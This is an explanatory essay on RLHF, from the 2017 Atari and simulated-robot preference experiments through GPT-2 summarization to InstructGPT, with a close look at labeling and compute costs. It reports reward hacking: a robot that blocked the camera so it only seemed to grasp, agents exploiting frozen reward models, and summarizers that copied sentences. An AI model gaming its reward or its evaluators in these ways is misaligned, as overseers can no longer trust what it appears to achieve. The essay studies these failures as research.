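# RLHF and InstructGPT as evidence of a large drop in the cost of alignment

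## What alignment costs and how training on human preferences works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. People choose the better of two outputs, and a second network learns to predict their choices. The first system is then trained to produce outputs that score well under those predictions. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed in 2017 that the method could train video-game agents and simulated robots. In January 2022 OpenAI announced InstructGPT, a set of models it had made by applying RLHF to its large language model GPT-3.

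The claim of a large drop in the cost of alignment rests on two figures from the InstructGPT work. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported that hired judges preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and their count is the usual measure of its size. That August, OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) reported that the tuning had taken less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. This second figure is for a different model, the 175-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT, though tuning the small version must have taken less.

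Alignment means making an AI system act as its developers and users intend. If alignment is expensive, a company that sells AI systems has a reason to skimp on it, because a competitor that skimps can offer a similar system sooner or for less. People cite the InstructGPT figures as evidence that alignment became cheap because they suggest that the expense is small and that customers like the result. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that the cost is "modest relative to pretraining", and that, for the kinds of tasks their customers brought, it made more sense for now to spend on aligning existing models than on training larger ones.

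### Why a text predictor need not answer

Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage in making a language model. Training runs a very large body of text, most of it from the internet, through the network. At each position the network outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The objective is to maximize the sum of log p(next token | all the tokens before it) over the whole text. The text needs no human labels. The result is called a pretrained model or base model, and GPT-3 was one example.

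Such a model continues text, and the text likely to follow a request often doesn't fulfil it. Jan Leike, who co-led the InstructGPT team, told Fortune (2022) that if a user asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might well continue with a request to explain climate change to a six-year-old, and then one about the big bang. This is quite a good guess, because the first request could easily come from a list of similar ones. Ouyang and colleagues give a similar example in French, which they picked to make the point. When asked for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 returned three more story requests, none of them with a frog, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

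Making the model larger does not fix this. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) prompts Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model with more than twice as many parameters as GPT-3, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model outputs the right name but then continues with an executive order, a deadline in gambling law and a definition of the year 2009. Users can partly work around the problem with a few-shot prompt, which puts worked examples before the request so that an answer becomes the natural continuation. Ouyang and colleagues attribute the problem to the training objective, which they call misaligned because predicting the next token of a webpage is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

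### Demonstrations, a reward model and reinforcement learning

The InstructGPT recipe has three steps, and Lambert still treats it as the canonical one. The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Paid workers, called labelers, write good answers to a set of prompts, and the pretrained model trains on these answers with the same next-token objective as before, so only the text changes. After enough examples, the model's most likely continuation of a question is an answer. SFT has two drawbacks. People must write every answer, and the model learns to reproduce particular texts token by token, with no information about what makes one acceptable answer better than another.

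The next step gets that information from comparisons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted a method for teaching behavior that people can recognize but not demonstrate, such as moving a robot with many joints and an inhuman shape. They also found that in some domains people found it easier to compare two clips of behavior than to score one. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A single ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

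From these comparisons the researchers train a reward model. It starts as a language model that has already gone through SFT. The researchers remove the last layer, which turned the network's internal state into token probabilities, and train what remains to output a single number, the reward, for a prompt and an answer. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the numbers to the labelers' choices. If answers A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that a labeler prefers A is

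$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives A a 2 and B a 1. The gap is 1, and the formula predicts that the labeler will choose A with probability 2.718 / (2.718 + 1), or about 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so rewards of 101 and 100 also give 73%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other.

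Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeler's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the labeler chose A and 1.31 if the labeler chose B, and in the second case the adjustment pushes the two rewards toward each other. Labelers make mistakes even on easy pairs, so the 2017 team assumed that one answer in ten was random. This keeps the predicted probability from getting too close to certainty when the two rewards are far apart.

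Reinforcement learning comes last. The SFT model receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the SFT model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which keeps each update small. Because the reward model does all the scoring at this stage instead of labelers, it can score as many answers as the computers can generate.

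The stand-in is imperfect, and this is where a good deal of the difficulty lies. A reward model has learned from a limited set of answers, and a system that trains hard against it can find odd answers that score well and that no labeler would like. Researchers call this over-optimization. To hold it back, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drifting from the starting model. For a prompt x and an answer y, the quantity that PPO maximizes is

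$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the probability that the SFT model gave to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made an answer ten times as probable as it was under the SFT model, its reward falls by 2.3β. The average of the log ratio over the model's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, so the penalty is called a KL penalty. Current textbooks still include this penalty. For example, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the whole step as a balance between expected reward and distance from a reference model, usually the SFT model.

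Under the penalty, the reinforcement step reweights answers that the starting model could already produce. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the exact solution to this trade-off: the ideal tuned model multiplies each answer's starting probability by e raised to the power reward/β, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. If two answers were equally likely at the start and their rewards differ by 1, the better one ends up with 73% of their combined probability when β is 1. When β is 0.1, the odds in its favour are about 22,000 to 1. An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward. PPO only approximates this solution, but it changes the probabilities in the same general way.

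OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced InstructGPT, offers much the same interpretation on other grounds. It suggests that the process "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts, since tuning with so little computation and data can teach the model only a limited amount. If most of the ability came from pretraining, tuning cost little partly because OpenAI had already paid for the pretraining.

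Tuning can also weaken abilities a model already had. InstructGPT's scores fell on some standard tests of question answering and translation. Its developers recovered most of the loss with PPO-ptx, a variant that mixes ordinary next-token training on pretraining text into the reinforcement step. This worked better than a stronger drift penalty. RLHF has since become one part of post-training, which covers all the training a model gets after pretraining. As Lambert describes it, post-training now also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

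### Leike's three alignment taxes

The cost of alignment is everything developers give up to make a model more aligned, including labor, computation, time and performance. It is also called an alignment tax, meaning the extra cost of an aligned model compared with an unaligned one. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike divides this tax by the form it takes.

A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with the unaligned model, such as InstructGPT's lower test scores. Leike prefers to express the loss as extra computation at inference (when the finished model is in use). If an aligned model needs T% more computation to match the unaligned model on some task, the tax on that task is T%. A model that must always generate two answers and keep the better one ("best-of-2") uses twice the computation, so its tax is 100%. Leike puts the tax at 40% for a model that needs best-of-4 on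 a tenth of its tasks. By the convention of his first example it should be 30%, because the model would have had to generate one of the four answers anyway. The tax can also be negative, and Leike thinks InstructGPT's was strongly negative for most uses because base models are so hard to steer. He adds that the labelers' preference for InstructGPT doesn't reflect content restrictions, which can make a model refuse legitimate requests.

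Development taxes cover the effort of doing the alignment work, which for RLHF includes building the software, paying labelers and researchers, and running the training. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT is 5–20% of what GPT-3 cost to develop, well above the share for computation alone. He also argues that most of this expense does not depend on the size of the model, so the same work on a model ten times larger would be a much smaller percentage of the total.

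The time-to-deployment tax is the delay between pretraining a model and producing a version aligned enough to release. For GPT-3, collecting data, training and evaluating took about nine months. By the time Leike wrote, his team could get to a pretty good model within three months because it could reuse code and data. He warns against assuming this speedup will continue, since he expects that more capable models will at some point need different techniques.

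How large an alignment tax a developer can tolerate depends on how it uses the model. Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive for a company selling access to a language model, because customers can easily switch. A laboratory that uses a model for its own alignment research could tolerate a much higher tax. If that research would cost 1% of the next system's budget with no tax, a 1,000% tax would raise the cost to 11%.

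### What the cost is lower than

A drop in cost needs something to drop from, and people who discuss RLHF have at least three different comparisons in mind.

The oldest comparison is with earlier ways of using human feedback. A person who scored everything a learning agent did would have to sit through hundreds or thousands of hours of its experience, which Christiano and colleagues considered prohibitively expensive. When a reward model did the scoring instead, their agents needed human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions with the environment. This reduced the human time needed to teach each behavior, but we can't infer from it what a language model costs to train.

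A developer can spend money on pretraining a larger model or on more tuning, and the labelers' preferences in the InstructGPT results suggest that tuning was the better buy in 2022. But this compares the two prices at only one moment. Tuning can look cheap because pretraining has become so expensive, and if Leike is right that development costs hardly vary with model size, the cost of tuning relative to pretraining will keep falling as models grow, even if no one finds a cheaper way to align them. Showing that the cost of alignment has fallen would require the price of the same improvement at two dates.

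The 2022 figures are least suited to judging the cost of making a system safe, which matters most for the larger hopes placed on RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first during training, and they say that perhaps their models' greatest limitation is that they mostly follow instructions even when doing so could cause harm. OpenAI said at the launch that safety also depended on reviewing customers' applications, filtering outputs and monitoring for misuse, and the cost of tuning includes none of these. In August 2022 OpenAI added that it did not expect RLHF to be enough for artificial general intelligence, because the method assumes that people can judge the outputs they are shown. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper, makes a more modest case for the early research, arguing that it is hard to make progress on the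 more difficult alignment problems before the basic solutions are in place.

This distinction still applies to newer models. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), models have become more aligned as they became more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. If so, a given improvement in alignment can get cheaper while a safe system gets more expensive. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike reports that simple interventions work very well on current models, but he calls this alignment "on easy mode" because researchers can read and understand what these models produce, and many of the interventions depend on this.

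## Atari games and simulated robots, 2017

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes its surroundings, acts and receives a reward, and it is trained to maximize its total reward over time. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. It is harder to write a reward formula for a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg, and a robot trained on a rough formula can earn a high reward without cleaning the table.

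The agents of 2017 needed too much practice for a person to hand out the rewards instead. Christiano and colleagues trained each Atari agent for 50 million steps, or about 926 hours of play at 15 steps per second. Paying someone the US minimum wage of $7.25 an hour to watch all of it once would cost about $6,700 per game. The team wanted to cut the amount of human feedback by several orders of magnitude.

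### Human feedback before 2017

Other researchers had already trained models to stand in for a human judge. In TAMER (Knox and Stone, 2009), a trainer watches an agent and marks its actions as good, neutral or bad. The agent learns to predict the marks and takes the action with the best predicted mark (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, 2019). It can continue after the trainer stops giving marks. But it considers only the predicted mark for its next action, and Christiano and colleagues thought this approach was unsuitable for complex behavior that takes many hours of experience to learn.

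*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern method of learning from comparisons to 2011, when Akrour and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues independently proposed that agents learn from preferences between behaviors. In Akrour's later systems, people compared whole runs of an agent. These systems handled small problems and movement tasks with four degrees of freedom, and they modeled the reward as a weighted sum of hand-picked features. In 2012, Wilson and colleagues used comparisons of short segments, much as the 2017 team would, but tested the idea only with simulated judges.

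The 2017 team worked on simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and on games without hand-picked features. By their own estimate, they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group in less than ten times the human time, because a short clip is much quicker to judge than a whole run. Their method therefore took more human hours than earlier preference learning, but those hours could teach more complex behavior.

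### Three processes at once

In the 2017 method, the agent and the reward model train while a person judges the agent's behavior. A program shows the person pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie or answers "can't tell". If the answer is "can't tell", the program discards the pair. The reward model trains on the answers collected so far, applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the sum of its predicted rewards over each clip.

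The reward model was an ensemble, usually of three networks, each trained on its own random sample of the comparisons. The agent received the average of their normalized predictions as its reward. The program also used the ensemble to select pairs of clips for a person to compare. It drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, used each network to predict which clip the person would prefer, and selected the pairs for which the predictions varied most.

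This way of choosing questions contributed little. In ablations, which remove one component at a time, the team found that choosing pairs at random worked better on some tasks. An overlapping team, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), dropped the ensemble in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* because it did no better than random choice and slowed training. Matthew Rahtz, who independently rebuilt the 2017 system, also chose clips at random after early experiments went better that way, according to the notes to his code, *learning from human preferences*. Most of the saving must therefore have come from the reward model.

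Clip length mattered more. People needed a moment to understand any clip, however short, so very short clips wasted their time. Above a certain length, judging time grew roughly in proportion to clip length, and the team tried to use the shortest clips for which this held. On the robot tasks, getting the same result with single frames instead of clips would have required many more comparisons.

### What the agents learned

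To measure success, the team mostly used tasks that already had a reward formula and hid it from the agent. In the Atari games, they covered the score with a black rectangle and withheld the signal that a life had ended. They also built a simulated judge that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. With this judge they could repeat each robot experiment five times and each Atari experiment three times, whereas they ran each task once with human judges.

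On eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a four-legged body run or a pendulum balance, agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task performed nearly as well as agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Depending on the task, a human comparison was between half as useful as a simulated one and equally useful. On Ant, the four-legged task, human feedback did clearly better, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that was standing upright. But the goals were fairly simple, with reward formulas that were at most quadratic in quantities such as position and speed. The paper acknowledges that a simpler reward model would have been enough for these tasks alone.

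The seven Atari games were harder, and each took 5,500 human comparisons. With the simulated judge, agents came close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong after only 3,300 comparisons, and did so more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert. On Breakout and SpaceInvaders they improved substantially but never matched it. Human comparisons usually worked as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of simulated ones, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated ones.

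Results from human and simulated feedback differed most on Qbert and Enduro. In Qbert, the player hops around a pyramid changing the color of its blocks. The agent with human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing, while agents with simulated feedback eventually scored near the level of ordinary reinforcement learning. In Enduro, a driving game, simulated feedback failed. An agent that moves at random hardly ever overtakes another car, which is what the true score rewards, and Ibarz and colleagues list the 2017 score with simulated comparisons as zero. People gave credit for any progress toward passing a car, and their agent beat the one trained on the real score with the same algorithm. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) were blunter about the failures in their summary for DeepMind, *Learning through human feedback*, than in the paper, writing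 that in a couple of games "like Qbert and Breakout it failed to work at all".

A single run with human feedback is weak evidence about any one game. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018), Rahtz reports that when he reran the simplest task in his version of the system, moving a dot to the middle of a square, only one run in three succeeded, even with settings that had worked before. The pattern across all fifteen tasks is more reliable than the result on Qbert or Enduro alone.

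The team also taught agents behaviors that had no reward formula. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300. Leike, Martic and Legg cite the backflip as an example of what a non-expert can teach, but according to the paper, the authors gave the feedback for all three behaviors themselves.

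*Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that OpenAI's researchers also tried the backflip the usual way, spending two hours writing a reward formula by hand, and that the resulting flip worked but was a lot less elegant. This is a single anecdote, but it compares learning from human feedback with what an engineer would otherwise have done, and feedback saved a little more than half of the human time.

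### What one run cost

The larger reductions in human feedback are relative to a person who scores every step. Christiano and colleagues reported using feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and claimed that the reward model reduced the need for human interaction by roughly a factor of a thousand. The factor calculated from the settings for a 50-million-step Atari run depends on what is counted.

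| One Atari run | Person scores every step | With a reward model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate judgments | 50 million | 5,500 | about 9,000 times |
| Steps a person sees | 50 million | 275,000 | about 180 times |
| Human hours | about 926 | about 5 | about 185 times |

Each comparison shows two clips of 25 steps, so 5,500 comparisons cover at most 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the run. That agrees with the figure of less than 1%. Christiano and colleagues' abstract on the conference website gives "about 0.1%" instead, as do Leike, Martic and Legg. That figure matches the factor of a thousand but not the Atari settings. The last row is the relevant one for the cost of labor, and a factor of nearly 200 is still a very large saving. The saving was smaller for the backflip, for which OpenAI reported about 70 hours of simulated experience and just under one hour of a person's time.

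In a footnote, the team estimated that the computing for an Atari run cost about $25, based on about a day of training on a rented machine with one graphics processor at about $700 a month. Five thousand comparisons took about five hours, or about $36 of labor at minimum wage. Ibarz and colleagues later assumed a slower pace of 750 comparisons an hour. At that pace, 5,500 comparisons would take a little over seven hours and cost about $53 at the same wage.

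The team concluded from these prices that reducing the number of labels was already bringing diminishing returns. The whole run costs $61. A method that needed a tenth of the labels would cut the total to about $29, but another tenfold reduction would cut it only to about $25, because the price of the computing would stay the same. The version that Christiano and colleagues published in the conference proceedings includes the factor of a thousand but omits the prices and this argument.

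Three of the same authors seem to have been less satisfied. Leike and colleagues wrote in June 2017 that the number of clip pairs a person had to review, several hundred to several thousand, "will need to be reduced" for real-world problems. The two positions are compatible if real problems need more expensive judges. If the five hours had required a specialist at $100 an hour, the labels would have cost $500 against $25 of computing, and a tenfold cut in labeling time would have reduced the total from $525 to $75. The argument about diminishing returns depends on cheap labor and quick judgments. Ibarz and colleagues kept looking for savings even on Atari, and found that if a person first demonstrated the game, the agent typically needed half the human time to reach the same performance.

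The $61 also leaves out the work of getting the system to run. Rahtz expected his reproduction to take three months as a side project, but it took eight. He spent about $850 on rented computers, about 34 times the computing price in the footnote, and lost a couple of months to a mistake in how his program scaled rewards and pixels. A team that already has working code doesn't have to repeat this development work for each new task.

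### Why the labeling could not stop early

In one ablation, the team collected all the comparisons at the start of training. Some of the resulting Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. Their rallies were extremely long and repeated the same sequence of events.

The early comparisons all came from an agent that played badly, so the reward model learned to rank only clips of bad play. As the agent improved, it reached situations unlike any that a person had judged, and the reward model's predictions there were unreliable. Leike and colleagues explain that the reward model can then predict too much reward for the wrong behavior, which leads the agent to learn it. With continued feedback, a person would soon see clips of the endless rally and prefer something else.

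More labels do not stop agents from exploiting a reward model if the labels are of an earlier agent's behavior. Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward models from their most successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any of nine games than agents that had learned alongside a changing reward model, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those games they had found loopholes, and the predicted reward rose while the true score fell. The researchers saw persistent exploitation of this kind only when the reward model was frozen.

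A developer therefore could not count on buying a set of labels once and reusing it for every later agent. People had to be available while the agent trained, which was inconvenient with contractors. They signed up for time slots in a spreadsheet and worked at uneven rates, which the 2017 team suspected was one reason human labels did worse than simulated ones. The work did lighten during training. The Atari schedule had 500 comparisons before training, followed by a labeling rate that fell to about an eleventh of its starting value by the end of the run.

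Reusing labels can work when they already cover nearly everything that might happen. Rahtz trained an agent to keep level with other cars in Enduro in about two and a half hours, most of it spent waiting for his judgments. With saved comparisons, he could repeat the training in half an hour. He noted that he had judged almost every position a car could have on the track, and wondered whether his reward model had simply memorized them.

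### Tasks a layperson could judge in seconds

The 2017 experiments showed a large fall in the cost of having people supply the reward for behavior that an untrained person can recognize almost at once. The contractors received a one- or two-sentence description of each task, and for Atari they first played the game for five minutes. Their instructions were to choose the clip in which "better things happen", and they took three to five seconds on an average pair. These experiments measured one part of alignment, whether an agent does the one thing its judges have in mind.

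Even here the judges could be wrong. OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth. The repair was easy, but someone first had to notice that the robot wasn't grasping the object.

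People also tried to teach behavior that the score didn't measure, with mixed results. This had helped in Enduro and Ant. But Ibarz and colleagues found that in Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game, their annotator punished deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about winning points. Between 5% and 10% of the human labels in that study were mistakes, which did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge.

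Each set of comparisons taught an agent only one behavior. The networks started with random parameters, and the comparisons used to teach an agent Pong did not help with Breakout. Ibarz and colleagues tried building the reward model with some layers from a network already trained to classify photographs, so that it might not have to learn visual features from scratch. This slightly reduced the number of labels needed on a few games.

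## GPT-2 and summarization, 2019–2020

In 2019 a team at OpenAI that included Paul Christiano started from a pretrained language model instead of the random parameters used in the Atari work. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) used the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. Both the model that wrote the text and the reward model that scored it began as copies of this network, because a network has to process language well before it can judge a piece of writing.

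### Four tasks for GPT-2

Two of the tasks concerned style. The model continued a short book excerpt by 24 tokens. In one task, labelers picked the most "positive and happy" of four continuations, and in the other, the most "vividly descriptive". A labeler had to read the excerpt only once to judge all four.

Five thousand of the labelers' choices were enough to tune GPT-2 for sentiment or description, about as many as one Atari game had taken. On 1,024 new excerpts, labelers preferred the tuned model to the untuned one 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for description. A model trained on 20,000 choices did no better. Ziegler and colleagues think pretraining may explain why so few labels were enough, since earlier work had shown that language models can learn to classify sentiment from a handful of examples. They also trained a model without new labels, using a reward from a program that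 classified product reviews as positive or negative. Labelers preferred the model trained on human choices to this one 77% of the time.

The other two tasks were to summarize news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and posts from Reddit. Many Reddit users end a long post with a one-line summary marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read), which gave the researchers human-written summaries to compare against. Each task took 60,000 four-way choices. Each reinforcement learning run covered two million generated texts, but the team did not report the GPU time or price.

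| Opponent of the 60,000-label model | Its win rate on Reddit posts | Its win rate on news articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without tuning | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 after supervised fine-tuning | 97% | 80% |
| The human-written summary | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the source | 45% | 40% |

The last row weakens the other three results, because after 60,000 labels the model's own judges preferred the summaries produced by a free rule, copying the first three sentences, to the model's.

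### Why the summarizers copied

The trained model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. It varied which sentences it copied, and it rarely copied openings such as "hi" or "hello".

Copying had an advantage because a sentence lifted from an article usually stays true. The instructions told labelers to mark down statements that did not appear in the source, but did not mention copying. In a check of 30 summaries per model on each dataset, 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate. Untuned GPT-2 produced 6 accurate summaries on each dataset, and the supervised fine-tuned model produced 8 on Reddit and 19 on news.

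Labelers also preferred copied sentences to the summaries people had written, which accuracy doesn't explain. In its announcement, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI disagreed with the labelers and judged the human summaries to be accurate and better at conveying the overall message. It suspected that labelers were taking a shortcut, because someone who wants to work fast can look for the summary that copies and select it without weighing what it leaves out.

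The labeling process made this hard to catch. Scale AI, a data-labeling company, supplied freelancers, mixed test questions with known answers into their work, and dropped people who did badly on them. The reward model trained on new labels throughout the run, as in 2017, so labels had to come back within about 30 minutes. Quality problems often surfaced only after a run had finished. Ziegler and colleagues later measured how often two people chose the same summary out of four. Random choices would match 25% of the time. On Reddit posts, two authors agreed 61% of the time, an author and a labeler 38%, and two labelers 46%. Labelers agreed with each other somewhat more often than with authors, which fits the idea that they shared a rule of their own.

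The number of labels understates what the team paid for, since Scale also had to test workers and throw away the answers of those who failed. The count is also a poor guide to whether the labels measured the right thing. The 2019 model was poorly aligned with the researchers, even though it was well aligned with the labelers they had hired.

Another run went wrong because the team introduced a bug while reorganizing the code. The bug reversed the sign of the reward, so training pushed the model toward whatever labelers would like least. Reversing the reward would normally produce gibberish, but the bug also affected the penalty for drifting from the original model, and the text stayed fluent. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote only that, however innocent the opening. The team was asleep during training and discovered the problem after it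 finished. They suggested giving labelers a way to halt a run, like the cord that Toyota workers can pull to stop the production line.

### What closer work with labelers cost

An overlapping team tried again the following year in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020). They trained models built like GPT-3, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They collected 64,832 comparisons between pairs of summaries. That is close to the 2019 number, although the 2019 labels were choices among four options, which carry more information than choices between two.

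OpenAI's researchers gave up continuous labeling and sent out large batches, retraining the models between them, which left time to check the work. *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that they used about 80 labelers, hired through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling firms. The team paid them by the hour rather than by the comparison, so nobody earned more by rushing. New labelers went through paid training, and the researchers kept those who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. Before comparing two summaries, labelers wrote down what each one seemed to mean without seeing the post, which exposed ambiguities that a reader of the post would miss. The researchers also dealt with the labelers directly, answering questions in a shared chat room and holding office hours and video calls, and they fired the weakest workers.

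On a subset that the researchers had also judged, labelers agreed with them 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Chance agreement here would be 50%, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2019. But labelers now agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another, whereas in 2019 they had done so far less often.

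The team also found that the 2019 labelers may have been right about the news articles. The new labelers again preferred the first three sentences to the reference summaries, and this time the researchers reviewed a sample of 143 judgments, in 20 of which the preference was strong. Thirteen of those 20 reference summaries left out a key point, and ten contained information that wasn't in the article. The references were highlights from the news sites, often written for someone who had already read the headline. Stiennon and colleagues concluded that the labelers' judgments were reasonable and trained on Reddit posts instead, where simple copying did badly.

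This work was expensive by the standards of 2017. The training labels took "thousands of labeler hours" and a good deal of the researchers' own time. Assuming 2,000 hours, the minimum consistent with that phrase, each comparison took nearly two minutes, compared with three to five seconds for a pair of Atari clips. At the $7.25 an hour used in the Atari estimate, the labor would have cost at least $14,500, about 400 times the cost of the labels for one game. The labelers' actual wages may have been quite different.

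The reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to one graphics processor running for 320 days. Stiennon and colleagues list this compute among the limitations of their work, but it was small compared with pretraining. They report settings in which PPO made four passes over a million summaries and trained two networks of equal size, one to write summaries and one to predict rewards. With at most 560 tokens in each post and summary combined, this amounts to about 4.5 billion tokens of training, or around 2% of the 200 to 300 billion used in pretraining. The share of machine time was probably higher, because generating text one token at a time uses hardware inefficiently.

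### A small model with feedback against a large one without

The main result resembles InstructGPT's best-known result, which came sixteen months later. Labelers compared each model's summaries with those that Reddit users had written for their own posts. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback won 61% of these comparisons. A supervised model ten times larger, trained to imitate the users' summaries, won only 43%. If the Bradley–Terry formula holds, the small model would win about 67% of direct comparisons with the large one.

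Part of the advantage came from length. Labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the feedback models learned to write close to the length limit. Correcting for length lowered the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model's win rate from 70% to 65%. Length explained about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size.

OpenAI concluded that human feedback was a more cost-effective way to get high-quality models on specific tasks than simply scaling up. The comparison between the two approaches supports this for a developer who already has a stock of mediocre examples. A larger supervised model gets better at imitating Reddit users, and the labelers didn't think Reddit users wrote very good summaries. Training on the labelers' comparisons corrected that target, which making the model ten times larger could not do.

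The comparison doesn't show whether labelers' time is better spent comparing summaries or writing them. The feedback models drew on thousands of hours of paid work, while the supervised models learned from summaries that cost the team nothing. For a fair test, the team would have had to pay labelers to write good summaries for the same number of hours. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this and say they didn't do it because it was too expensive.

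It is also hard to tell which of the changes since 2019 helped most. The number of labels hardly changed, but the labelers, the base models, the schedule and parts of the algorithm all did. The new models also went through supervised fine-tuning first. In 2019, that step alone had reduced whole-sentence copying on Reddit posts from 71% to 6%, though the labelers at the time liked the results less.

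The labels collected for the 2020 models, unlike the Atari labels, were also useful for a second task, so a developer could spread their cost over related tasks. The feedback covered only summaries of Reddit posts, yet with no further training the 6.7-billion-parameter model summarized news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries. Its reward model's predictions matched labelers' judgments of news summaries 66.5% of the time, while the labelers agreed with one another 66.9% of the time.

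Researchers outside OpenAI later confirmed the general pattern in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024). They rebuilt the system from scratch with Pythia, a family of openly available models, and described more than 20 details that the method needs to work. The larger Pythia models wrote better summaries, and those with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters beat the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released.

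### How many labels a larger model replaces

Stiennon and colleagues also measured how the amount of training data and the size of a reward model affect its accuracy. They trained seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons, and tested how often each one predicted a labeler's choice on new pairs. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8 points.

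These two numbers give an exchange rate between labels and model size. A tenfold increase in size is 3.32 doublings, which should add 3.32 × 1.8 = 6.0 points. To gain 6.0 points from labels alone takes 6.0 / 1.1 = 5.4 doublings, or about 43 times as many labels:

$$10^{1.8/1.1} \approx 43$$

A team with 64,000 comparisons would need about 2.8 million to match the performance of a reward model ten times larger trained on the original set. At two minutes each, the extra comparisons would take about 90,000 hours to label.

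This extrapolation is too rough to budget from. Because of rounding, the true gain per doubling could be anywhere from 1.05 to 1.15 points for labels and from 1.75 to 1.85 for model size, which puts the multiple between 33 and 58. The experiment covered only three doublings of the data, so 2.8 million labels lie far outside it. Accuracy also can't keep rising at a steady rate. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model trained on all the data was already approaching the accuracy of a single person, and people disagree too much for anyone to predict every choice. The comparison is safer within the tested range, where going from 8,000 labels to 64,000 raised accuracy about as much as making the model 3.6 times larger.

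*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), a later OpenAI study, found that reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Larger models improved faster after that point but didn't reach it much sooner, which suggests that a larger model can't replace the first few thousand labels. The researchers add that this contradicts some of their other internal findings.

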